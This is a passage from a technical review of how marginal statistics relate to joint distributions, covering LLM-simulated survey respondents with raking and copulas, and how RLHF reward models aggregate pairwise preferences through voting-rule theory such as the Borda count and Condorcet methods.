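In an extra run, Huang and colleagues raked the same questionnaires to marginals taken from the human answers, which gave the most informative result about recovering a joint distribution. The error for pairs of questions about the same value fell from 0.022 to 0.002, so about nine tenths of the remaining error came from wrong marginals. For sets of four questions, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.020. The questionnaire model had learned the dependence between closely related questions very well, but it was less accurate about links between different values.

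A fairly small linked sample was enough to learn much of the dependence. With 1,000 training respondents, the pattern error on unseen ESS11 questions was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for single-question training. Both methods had equally inaccurate marginals, so the difference came from the dependence. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the full training set of 28,268 people because the test populations differ.

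Even with the full training set, the simulated respondents differed measurably from people. FullRespondent-LLM's answer patterns differed from the human data by 0.021, while two random resamples of the human data differed from each other by less than 0.001. The same language model without survey training had an error of 0.124, so FullRespondent-LLM reduced the error by 83%. Single-question training had already reduced it by about 70%.

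### A pricing decision

Huang and colleagues also used simulated answers to set a price and a stock level for small treats. They trained each method on 294 people and had it generate how often each simulated customer buys and the price range of their latest purchase. They treated that price range as the customer's spending limit. Expected demand at a given price is the number of purchases by people whose limit is at least that high, so it depends on how buying frequency and spending limits are related. They then used the answers of 97 other people to calculate the profit from the chosen price and stock level.

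FullRespondent-LLM made the highest profit at both unit costs tested. The untrained model predicted about 1.2 purchases per person each month at its chosen price, while the held-out answers implied 0.3, so most of its stock went unsold. But FullRespondent-LLM's advantage over sequential training was small, and the 95% intervals for the difference in profit included zero at both costs. Huang and colleagues also chose these costs after the original run, and past spending is only a rough guide to what people would pay. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that adding the raking step leads to better decisions than sequential training.

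### When wrong marginals make the joint distribution worse

Let P be the distribution of the generated questionnaires, and let Q_a and Q_t be the results of raking them to estimated and to true marginals. As the earlier split of the error implies, raking to the estimated marginals brings the joint distribution closer to the truth if and only if

KL(Q_t‖Q_a) < KL(Q_t‖P)

The right side is the improvement that perfect marginals would bring, and the left side is the loss from errors in the estimated marginals. P, Q_a and Q_t all have the same odds ratios, so the dependence error affects neither side. The comparison therefore depends on whether the share model or the questionnaire model has the better marginals. A developer can largely check this without linked data, by comparing both models' marginals with the answers of a human sample.

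Suppose the generated questionnaires in the two-question example have the right odds ratio and the right share for B, but a share of 57% for A instead of the true 60%. Their KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.002. Raking reduces the divergence if the share model estimates 59% for A, but increases it about seven times, to 0.016, if the model estimates 52%.

In the ESS11 test, the share model's marginals were good enough to help. The pattern error fell at every step as Huang and colleagues moved the raking targets from the questionnaire model's own marginals to the share model's.

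They also gave each group another group's marginals. The average error in single-question shares within groups rose from 0.024 to 0.045, worse than without raking. The pattern error for four questions hardly changed (0.060 and 0.062). The pattern scores therefore seem insensitive to errors within groups. A developer who cares about particular groups should check each group's marginals separately.

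### What a finite pool does to the guarantee

Raking to the true marginals cannot increase the KL divergence from the truth if the starting distribution gives some probability to every answer set that occurs among humans. A finite pool of questionnaires usually doesn't meet this condition. The 12 unseen ESS11 questions have six options each, so there are about 2.2 billion possible answer sets, but the method generated about 450,000 questionnaires. If a human answer set is missing from the pool, the KL divergence is infinite, as with an empty cell in a survey sample.

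Total variation is still informative. If 5% of people have answer sets that are missing from the pool, at least 5% of the simulated population will be in the wrong cells, whatever the weights. Huang and colleagues also prove that total variation is at most the missing share plus a term for errors in dependence and marginals among the answer sets in the pool.

Matching marginals takes a much smaller pool of generated questionnaires than covering combinations of answers. Among 1,000 questionnaires, an answer with a probability of 1% is almost certain to appear, but a complete answer set with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent. In the ESS11 test, the largest gap between a marginal and its target fell from about 20 percentage points with one questionnaire per person to 0.1 points with 16. A developer who checked only the marginals could easily overlook the missing combinations.

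### Effective sample size as a warning

Strong corrections can also leave a few simulated people with most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If 100 people have equal weights, the ESS is 100. If one person has all the weight, it is 1. In the ESS11 test, raking to the share model's marginals reduced the effective sample size to 58% of the pool.

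A low effective sample size indicates that the pool's marginals were far from their targets and that estimates will be noisy, but it doesn't measure whether the dependence is right. Raking the previous section's model, which answered yes too often, recovers the true table but leaves an effective sample size of 55%. A pool of independent answers that already has the right marginals stays at 100%, even though its joint distribution is wrong.

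*SemaPop* (Qin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of additional rounds of raking. The paper is about population synthesis, which creates artificial residents for simulations of transport and cities. A language model writes a short description of each person in a dataset, and a neural network learns to generate people with 23 attributes from such descriptions. Qin and colleagues trained one version of the network with a penalty for wrong marginals and one without. They then raked a fixed set of generated people to the marginals of five attributes, including age, income and use of public transport, for 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds.

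Five rounds of raking helped both versions. With further raking, the version trained with the penalty remained stable, while the other's errors grew for both single attributes and pairs. Effective sample size fell in both versions, but less in the one with the penalty. The errors probably grew because a few heavily weighted people had unusual values on the 18 attributes that weren't raked. It therefore seems better to get the marginals roughly right during training and use raking only for a small correction.

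The reference population was synthetic, built from Swedish statistics, so the experiment shows how raking behaves but not how well the method would reproduce a real population. It also illustrates that marginal error is a poor guide to whether the combinations are right. Qin and colleagues compared nine generators with almost the same marginal error, but the share of generated people whose full combination of attributes occurred in the reference population ranged from 4% to 74%.

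### Reweighting people or editing their answers

Developers can edit answers until each question's marginal is right, instead of reweighting questionnaires. Kumagae and Kaneko made these edits at random. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* changes each simulated person's answer probabilities with an order-preserving map, so someone who leans more than another person towards the high end of a scale still does after the edit.

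On a seven-point scale, most edits can move an answer to a neighbouring option, so much of the dependence survives. But for yes-no questions, the map turns each yes into a no with the same probability, so it weakens dependence as much as changing answers at random does.

Drawing answers separately has a similar drawback. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 models that return a probability for each option. Drawing each answer at random from these probabilities brought the marginals closer to human ones than rounding to the expected answer did, but it lowered the match with human correlations for all 14 models, and by more than half for seven.

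Editing keeps every simulated person, so the effective sample size doesn't fall, and it can produce combinations missing from the pool. Reweighting is better when the pool is large and its dependence is trustworthy. Neither method adds dependence that the simulated people lacked. In the persona experiments, models asked to answer from demographic profiles had nearly the same error in their correlations with and without an extra reweighting step.

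### Other sources of dependence

A survey too small to give precise marginals can still help estimate dependence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a Gaussian copula to 163 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work. They scored simulated samples by how well their pattern of correlations matched that of 263 employees, with 1 as a perfect match. The copula scored 0.81, the same as the best of 47 language models given only people's profiles. Independent draws from the human marginals scored zero.

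The 263 employees used for comparison included the 163 used to fit the copula, which favoured it. Against the other 100, the copula and the best language model scored 0.77 and 0.78, and a second sample of 100 real people averaged only 0.73, so the test is too small to rank the top methods. The copula also estimates 2,278 pairwise correlations from 163 people and assumes no structure among three or more answers beyond those correlations. The same kind of model came closest to real respondents in Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage test, but there it was fitted to the same people used for scoring.

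Results from an even smaller sample depend heavily on the method. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers from 74 South Koreans and tried to reproduce the correlations between 12 personal characteristics and the ability to tell true from false claims about Covid-19. Two versions that differed only in how the model output its answers scored 0.60 and 0.85, where 1 means that all 12 correlations match. Prompting the model one question at a time, without any of the 74 people's answers, gave a score of 0.80.

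The dependence can come from another place or an earlier year. Planners often know only the marginals for a district but have full records for the surrounding region. They can rake the regional records to the district's marginals, assuming that the odds ratios are the same in both. The same approach works with an older survey if the odds ratios haven't changed since.

*Copula-based transferable models for synthetic population generation* (Jutras-Dubé, Al-Khasawneh and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the two places share a copula. The method converts each record to percentile ranks, trains a generator on the ranks, and converts the generator's output back using the target area's marginals. Unlike raking, the generator can produce combinations that never occurred in the original records. In tests with US census survey data, the method beat raking for transfers between counties and from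 larger to smaller areas.

That study may understate how well raking can perform. In a test within Maryland, raking used a seed containing 80% of the state's records, and its error for combinations of five traits was 3.2, compared with 1.7 for the best generators and 5.3 for independent draws. Raking with a seed that large should have done better, so the gap probably depends partly on how the researchers implemented it.

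"The same dependence" can also mean different things for raking and for a copula. Suppose the region has the two-question table with an odds ratio of 6, but in the district 80% say yes to A and 50% to B. Raking keeps the odds ratio at 6 and gives a yes-yes share of 46.3%. A copula filled in by straight-line interpolation gives a share of 45% and an odds ratio of 3.9. We can't tell from the marginals which is right, though here the shares differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

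*Latent-Predisposition Personas* draws on theory and research about how citizens form political views. It gives each simulated person a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and opinions that depart from their party's line on particular issues. Less engaged people depart from it more often. The method draws all of these traits at random rather than taking them from anyone's survey answers.

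The paper compares methods at the same level of consistency between a simulated person's repeated answers, because random answering would also weaken exaggerated correlations. In the first of three US surveys, the method's error in the correlations with Qwen was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. The method had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open-weight model. However, its designers used linked answers from half of one survey to choose among 32 versions, so the theory wasn't the only source of information about dependence.

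### Spending a limited number of human answers

Human answers can train a simulator or correct its estimates. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared these uses. Their correction estimates a population average as

λ × (average simulated answer) + average over the human sample of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

The second term measures the simulator's typical error on people whose real answers are known. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the simulator.

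Correction with 100 human answers reduced the average error of four simulation methods from 35–86% to 3–5%. Most of that accuracy came from the human answers, since adding the simulator helped only about as much, on average, as adding one to seven people to a sample of 100. In a separate test on diet data with 1,000 human answers, the error was lowest when 200 were used for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

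This advice applies to estimating one average. The correction leaves the simulated answers as biased as before, so it doesn't produce a better simulated population. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning if the simulator itself is the goal.

The formula can help with dependence if the human data link each person's answers across questions. A developer could code each person as 1 if they say yes to both A and B and 0 otherwise, and the corrected average would then estimate the share who say yes to both. Adding this share to the raking targets would correct the simulator's odds ratio for that pair. Each further combination needs its own estimate, so this method suits a few important pairs better than a whole questionnaire.

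A joint simulation can sensibly take its marginals from large unlinked surveys, which are cheap, and save linked questionnaires for learning and testing the dependence. Krsteski and colleagues' 20–80 split doesn't establish how many linked questionnaires to use for each.

### How held-out linked data could refute the assumption

For exact recovery, each source must have the right dependence after raking, including any structure among three or more answers. The reasons to believe this differ, and so does the evidence that would count against it:

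| Source of dependence | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on questionnaires | Learned dependence carries over to new questions or places | Different odds ratios among new respondents |
| Small survey with a Gaussian copula | Its correlations hold in the population, with no extra structure among three or more answers | Triples of answers much more or less common than predicted |
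| Older survey or another place | Odds ratios, or the copula, are the same there | Different dependence in a current local sample |
| People who stayed in a panel | Chance of staying is a product of one factor per wave | Different odds ratios once researchers trace and interview those who left |
| Theory of opinion | The theory describes this population | Wrong correlations on issues not used to tune the method |

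The test sample must come from the target population. With Franguridi and colleagues' panel method, for example, a test sample held out from the people who stayed in the panel would have the same distorted odds ratio as the other stayers, so the test would seem to confirm that ratio. Similarly, testing on more people from the original region can't show whether the dependence differs in the district.

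A modest sample can be enough to test the borrowed odds ratio for a single pair of questions. If the true odds ratio is 6 but the borrowed one is 3, a random sample of 200 people would detect the difference at the 5% significance level about 57% of the time, and a sample of 400 would do so about 86% of the time. But twenty questions form 190 pairs, and about ten of them would fail such a test by chance even if every odds ratio were right. Researchers should therefore adjust for the number of tests or choose the important pairs in advance. A sample of this size can show that a source of dependence is wrong, but it is far too small to confirm how common every combination of answers to a long questionnaire is.

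## What do people's pairwise choices reveal about the joint distribution of their preferences?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pool annotators' choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the chat model to earn high scores from it. For each pair, the pooled choices give the share of people who prefer one response to the other, such as 60% preferring A to B. These shares are marginals of an unknown distribution over people's complete rankings. They are enough to apply several well-known voting rules, but they don't determine how many people like each response best. To learn that, developers need choices among three or more responses, or several choices linked to the same person.

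### Rankings as a joint distribution

Comparing A with B is a yes-no question, "Do you prefer A to B?", and a person's ranking determines their answers to all such questions. With three options, there are three questions and eight possible sets of answers. Two of those sets are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so a person with consistent preferences must have one of the other six, which correspond to the six possible rankings. The share of people who prefer A to B is the sum of the shares who hold each of the three rankings that put A above B.

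Two very different populations can have the same pairwise shares:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | Half B-A-C, half C-A-B |
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| First choices | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |

B is nobody's first choice in population 1, and A is nobody's first choice in population 2. A Bradley–Terry reward model would give all three options the same score in both populations, and also in a third where everyone chooses by flipping a coin.

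B comes first for people who prefer it to both A and C, so its first-choice share is the overlap of two pairwise shares. Here the Fréchet bounds allow that overlap to be anything from 0 to 50%. The maximum-entropy distribution makes all six rankings equally common and puts B first for a third of people, which is wrong for both populations.

Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so the distribution over rankings has 23 free shares, but there are only 6 pairwise shares. With ten options, there are 3,628,799 free shares and 45 pairwise shares.

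### Which voting rules need more than pairwise shares?

In 1977 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn classified voting rules by the information they require. Endriss (2024), in *Voting Rules*, summarises the three classes:

- **C1** rules need only the winner of each pairwise contest. Copeland's rule, which favours options that beat many rivals, is an example.
- **C2** rules also need the size of each majority. They include the Borda count and ranked pairs.
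- **C3** contains all other rules, such as the single transferable vote, whose single-winner form is instant runoff.

Pairwise shares are therefore enough to determine the result under any rule in C1 or C2. Fishburn intended the scheme only for Condorcet methods, which elect the option that beats every other head to head whenever such an option exists. Most familiar Condorcet methods are in C1 or C2, although Dodgson's and Young's are in C3.

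The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a person ranks below it. An option's average score across people equals the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each other option, so it can be computed without knowing which choices came from the same person. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) states the same fact in terms of margins of victory.

Plurality elects the option with the most first choices. In the example, A and C tie in population 1, while B and C tie in population 2. Instant runoff also starts from first choices. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, give an example with a Democrat (D), a moderate Republican (M) and a more extreme Republican (R):

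| Ranking | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D-M-R | 40% | 37% |
| D-R-M | 0% | 3% |
| R-M-D | 32% | 29% |
| M-R-D | 28% | 31% |

In both elections, M beats D by 60% to 40% and R by 68% to 32%, and R beats D by 60% to 40%. The Borda count and every Condorcet method elect M both times. Instant runoff eliminates M in the first election and elects R, but in the second it eliminates R and elects M. An analyst with only pairwise data, however much, could not determine whether M or R would win under instant runoff.

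### Why reward models follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count if all pairs are equally likely to come up for comparison. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and let u(a) be the fitted score of a. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for every response a,

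average over b of 1/(1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))) = average over b of p(a, b)

The right side is the response's average win rate, which is its Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is the win rate that the fitted scores imply, and it is higher for responses with higher scores, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Fitting the reward model calibrates it to marginals, since the fit matches one average win rate per response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the same fit as finding, among the pairwise shares that a single set of scores could produce, those closest in KL divergence to the observed shares.

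The option with the highest Borda count can lose a majority vote to another option. Suppose 60% of people rank A-B-C and 40% rank B-C-A. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the reward model scores B highest even though 60% of people prefer A to B. A would score highest if C were removed, or if nearly all the comparisons were between A and B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating the fitted score as a neutral "human preference", because it depends on which comparisons people see and how the loss combines them.

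The rule also rewards strategic answers. If the 60% who favour A dishonestly ranked B last, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would win.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the choices, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the resulting policy also follows the Borda count.

Pairwise shares also don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose including this information reduces the benefit by 0.1 units for each of the 80% who are high-income and raises it by 1 unit for each of the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 0.12, but 80% of applicants would give feedback against including it.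 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The reward model does recover it in one favourable case, when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response.

They also built reward models that give each response a distribution of scores, to flag responses that people judge differently. They trained one on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without labeling which criterion applied to each pair. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot misbehave. Using the low end of each response's score distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only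 from 68% to 66%. The method is useful for spotting disagreement, but it estimates only the marginal distribution of scores for each response and assumes that the scores of two responses are independent.

### Getting more from the same shares

How much do people lose when developers have only pairwise choices? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model in which a higher β means less random choices. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

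(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility.

Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a pairwise vote. For large β, its distortion is about β/2, the best possible, while RLHF's is at least about β. When the policy must also stay close to the original model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Both methods use the same pairwise shares, so a developer can improve the worst case without collecting new data. The lower bound still applies to both methods when each person makes several comparisons, because neither uses the links between one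 person's comparisons.

These are worst cases, and outcomes in real populations may be much better. The results also concern average utility, which a policy can raise even if it misrepresents how views are distributed.

Ensembles of reward models are meant to preserve that distribution. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which matches the vote fraction on every pair, proves that a small ensemble is enough, since the number of reward models needed for an average calibration error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. In the ranking example, two models achieve zero error. The two models could rank A-B-C and C-B-A, or B-A-C and C-A-B, and either ensemble would be perfectly pairwise-calibrated to both populations. The paper proposes deriving a separate policy from each reward model. A developer who used the first ensemble for population 2 would therefore offer a policy that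 favours A, which is nobody's first choice, and none that favours B, which half the people like best.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead seeks a single policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size. It uses the pairwise shares to infer which population distributions are possible, and has a setting that trades off proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner. A policy proportional to first choices would pick A and C half the time each for population 1, and B and C half the time each for population 2. But the pairwise shares are the same for both populations and symmetric across the three options, so any method that relies on them and doesn't favour an option by design must pick each a third of the time. That may be an acceptable compromise in population 1, where B is everyone's second choice, but it isn't proportional to first choices.

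### Choosing from three or more options

Asking people to pick the best of three responses adds information even if each person answers only once. People who prefer B to C either like B best of all three or rank A-B-C, so

share ranking A-B-C = share preferring B to C − share choosing B from all three

This subtraction gives 50% − 0% = 50% in population 1 and 50% − 50% = 0% in population 2. It works for every ranking, so pairwise and best-of-three shares together identify the shares of all six rankings. Choosing B from three options combines two comparisons in one answer, much as a composite survey question does.

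*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for longer lists of options, assuming that people's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. If all the average utilities are equal, people split 50/50 on every pair whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices don't show which options appeal to the same people. With three options, there are only three pairwise percentages, too few to determine the model's four free parameters. Choices of a favorite from three options at a time identify all the averages and correlations, up to an overall shift and scale, for any number of options.

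Without the normal assumption, best-choice shares stop being enough at four options. The last column below counts the free numbers they supply when people choose from every possible menu, meaning every set of two or more options:

| Options | Free ranking shares | Pairwise shares | Best-choice shares from all menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 49 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 45 | 4,097 |

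In what economists call the random utility framework, each person picks the option they value most, and differences between people make the choices look random. Fishburn showed in 1998 that different distributions of preferences can produce identical choice shares, as Yi-Hsuan Lin recounts in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations. In one, half rank A-B-C-D and half rank B-A-D-C. In the other, half rank A-B-D-C and half rank B-A-C-D. Both populations produce the same choice shares from every menu, and even the same shares of each complete ranking of any three options. The only difference is that people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but D to C in the second.

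The choice shares identify how often an option ranks below every member of one set and above all the remaining options, a result that goes back to Jean-Claude Falmagne's work in 1978 and that *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) uses. In both populations, for example, C ranks below A and B and above D for half the people. How the order at the top of a ranking is related to the order at the bottom remains unknown.

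Lin reviews several ways to fill that gap. Suleymanov's assumes that, given which options rank at the top, their order is independent of the order of the rest. In the example, this would assign 25% to each of the four rankings, whichever population was the true one. As with statistical matching, the dependence missing from the data comes from the assumption.

The joint distribution can also be recovered when the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility. Choices between one lottery and slightly altered versions of it then reveal the distribution of every linear combination of people's utilities, which determines the joint distribution by the Cramér–Wold theorem. Lin proves that the joint distribution is still unique if people are also averse to disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, another modest generalisation, it is no longer unique once there are four or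 more prizes, so a small change in what we assume about individuals can decide whether choice shares identify the joint distribution.

### Linking one person's choices

Linked choices observe the missing dependence directly. With three options and consistent preferences, two choices per person are enough. Suppose one random group of annotators compares A with B and B with C. Anyone who picks A and then B must rank A-B-C, and anyone who picks B and then C must rank C-B-A. The other two patterns show only that B is first or last:

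| Choices | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A-B-C |
| B over A, C over B | C-B-A |
| B over A, B over C | B-A-C or B-C-A |
| A over B, C over B | A-C-B or C-A-B |

A second random group compares A with B and A with C, which identifies the shares of B-A-C and C-A-B in the same way. Subtracting those shares from the last two rows of the table gives the shares of B-C-A and A-C-B, so all six are known. The first group alone would distinguish the two example populations, because B is always in the middle in population 1 and never in population 2.

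With four options, recording each person's choices between A and B and between C and D distinguishes Li and colleagues' two populations. But two choices per person no longer identify every distribution of rankings, since the joint shares for all pairs of comparisons supply at most 17 of the 23 free numbers. Three choices per person are enough, because people rank A-B-C-D exactly when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to D. The share of a group that makes all three of these choices is therefore that ranking's share, and other groups can be asked the corresponding comparisons for other rankings.

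With m options, m − 1 linked choices per person are enough to recover the joint distribution if different groups compare neighbouring options along different chains. Ten options would require nine choices per person and up to 1.8 million chains. Developers would therefore have to simplify even with linked data, perhaps by assuming a small number of types of people.

Current datasets rarely link that many choices to the same person. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and the votes concerned many different prompts. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) adds that many large preference datasets are anonymous. Recording a random identifier for each annotator would at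 least preserve the links that exist, though it would carry some privacy risk.

### When people choose inconsistently

The six-ranking method assumes that people always choose the option they prefer. Suppose instead that each choice in population 1 has an independent 10% chance of being a mistake. In the first group, 41% of annotators would seem to rank A-B-C and 41% C-B-A. The other 18% would seem to put B first or last, although nobody in the population does. Adding annotators would reduce the sampling error in these figures but not the bias caused by mistaken choices.

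As with survey answers, one choice per person cannot separate stable disagreement from random choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that it also cannot reveal how many people have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same person the same question again solves the first problem. If repeated answers are independent apart from the person's stable tendency, then

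persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves)

Persistent disagreement is 1 for two firm, equal camps and 0 if everyone has the same tendency. When each option gets 50% of the choices, two random people disagree half the time. If people also contradict themselves 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. Repeating questions still can't show how many people have no preference, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend also letting annotators abstain. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would seem more certain than they are, so the repeats should be spaced apart.

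Repeated comparisons by the same user also help estimate average utility. Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and 40% prefer B by 4. B is better on average by 0.4 points, but A wins 53.6% of single comparisons because the logistic curve flattens out, so the minority's stronger preference adds little to B's win rate. Repeated comparisons reveal that some users choose A 88% of the time and others only 2%. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* proves that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, and that no method can do better. Simply averaging each user's estimated scores requires a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ². The theorem assumes that the randomness of people's choices is known, and it covers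 recovering the average utilities but not the joint distribution.

Strong enough assumptions about the population can sometimes replace linked choices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if a population consists of two types of people, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, pairwise comparisons identify both types except in rare special cases. This is plausible because with five options the model has nine parameters and there are ten pairwise shares. But the result depends on the population really consisting of two types whose members choose this way.

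Recovering more types requires longer rankings. Li and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to complete rankings. Under this theorem, with k types and rankings of m options, some pairs of different mixtures are indistinguishable whenever m ≤ 2k − 1. In their synthetic test, a model trained on pairwise choices sorted rankings into three or four types no better than chance, but it recovered the types when trained on longer rankings.

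The proposed remedy is to lengthen each ranking with extra responses generated by a language model and assume that people would rank these below the originals. On two datasets, this improved the accuracy of sorting rankings into types by 43.7% on average over simpler methods. A trained ranking model scored about 81% of the extra responses below the originals. But no annotator ranked them, so any extra identifying power comes from the assumptions about how people would rank them.

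### Weighting annotators to match a population

Annotators are rarely a random sample, so a developer may weight them until their age, sex, education or income matches census marginals. This is raking, applied to annotators instead of survey respondents. In the college example, 20% of the assistant's users have low incomes. If 40% of applicants actually do, each low-income user gets a weight of 2 and each high-income user 0.75. Support for including the grant information then rises from 20% to 40%. That is still a minority, because the weights correct each income group's share but don't account for how much each person cares.

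Like other raking on background traits, the correction fails if participants' preferences differ from those of nonparticipants with the same traits. For example, low-income students who pay for an AI assistant may already know more about grants than those who don't, and weighting by income cannot correct for that.

Standard reward model training also weights every comparison equally, so someone who makes 30 comparisons has 30 times the influence of someone who makes one. To represent people equally, developers should divide each annotator's weight by the number of comparisons they made.

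Choices are harder to interpret when people's preferences affect which comparisons they see. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so those who compare two poems probably like poetry more than average. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows that choice shares can then reflect who saw a set of options instead of what the whole population prefers. It derives bounds on the distribution of preferences from the choice shares and how often each set of options appears. Randomly assigning comparisons avoids the problem, but it means asking people about prompts they would never have written.

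Weighting can make pairwise shares more representative, but if each person contributes only one anonymous comparison, the shares are still marginals. If annotators make several linked choices, each weight applies to all of a person's choices, and the sample can be used to estimate how those choices depend on one another. A developer could then rake the rankings from a small linked sample, reweighting them to match the pairwise shares from a much larger pool of single comparisons. With three options, the distribution over rankings has five free parameters. The pool would determine three of them, and the linked sample would determine the other two.

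## Which decisions need the joint distribution, and which need only the marginals?

Marginals are enough to calculate any population average that adds up a separate contribution from each answer, but not one where the contribution of one answer depends on another, such as the share of people who hold both of two views.

### Sums of single answers

Let y be a person's complete set of answers and f(y) any number calculated from it. If people can give every combination of answers, the marginals determine the population average of f, whatever the joint distribution, if and only if f is a sum of functions of single answers:

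f(y₁, …, yₘ) = g₁(y₁) + … + gₘ(yₘ)

One half of the proof follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each gⱼ depends only on the marginal for question j.

For the other half, suppose f is not such a sum. Then for some pair of questions, the effect on f of changing one answer depends on the other answer. Otherwise we could start from any fixed questionnaire, change its answers one at a time until it matched y, and add up the effects, which would make f a sum after all. So there are answers a and a′ to one question and b and b′ to the other, with all remaining answers held fixed, for which

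f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) ≠ f(a, b′) + f(a′, b)

In one population, half the people answer (a, b) and half answer (a′, b′). In another, half answer (a, b′) and half answer (a′, b). The two populations have the same marginals but different averages of f. In any population that includes all four kinds of people, moving a few from (a, b) to (a′, b) and the same number from (a′, b′) to (a, b′) also changes the average of f without changing any marginal.

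The result requires answers that can vary freely, so it doesn't apply when one answer implies another. For example, everyone who voted last year has voted at some time, so the share who did both is the share who voted last year. Ornstein's theorem about additive models in MRP is a case of the same result, with background traits in place of answers.

The two populations from the start, with marginals of 60% and 50%, compare as follows:

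| | Odds ratio of 6 | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of yes answers per person | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average number of questions on which two random people disagree | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Share saying yes to both | 40% | 30% |
| Variance of the number of yes answers | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.58 | 0 |

Cronbach's alpha is a standard measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. For r questions, Huang and colleagues give it as

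α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the answers' variances / variance of the total score)

The marginals determine the variance of each answer but not the variance of the total score. In the test on teachers from unseen countries, single-question training and FullRespondent-LLM had the same average error on single questions (0.012) with Qwen3.5-9B. But the average error in alpha, which measures a questionnaire's reliability, was 0.772 for single-question training and 0.003 for FullRespondent-LLM. A researcher who used teachers simulated by the single-question model to evaluate a questionnaire would probably discard a reliable one.

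Clusters of opinion also depend on the joint distribution. Suppose ten yes-no questions each divide a population in half. Two random people then disagree on five questions on average. If the population consists of two opposed camps, every pair of people agrees on everything or on nothing. If the answers are independent, there are no camps, and about two thirds of pairs disagree on four, five or six questions.

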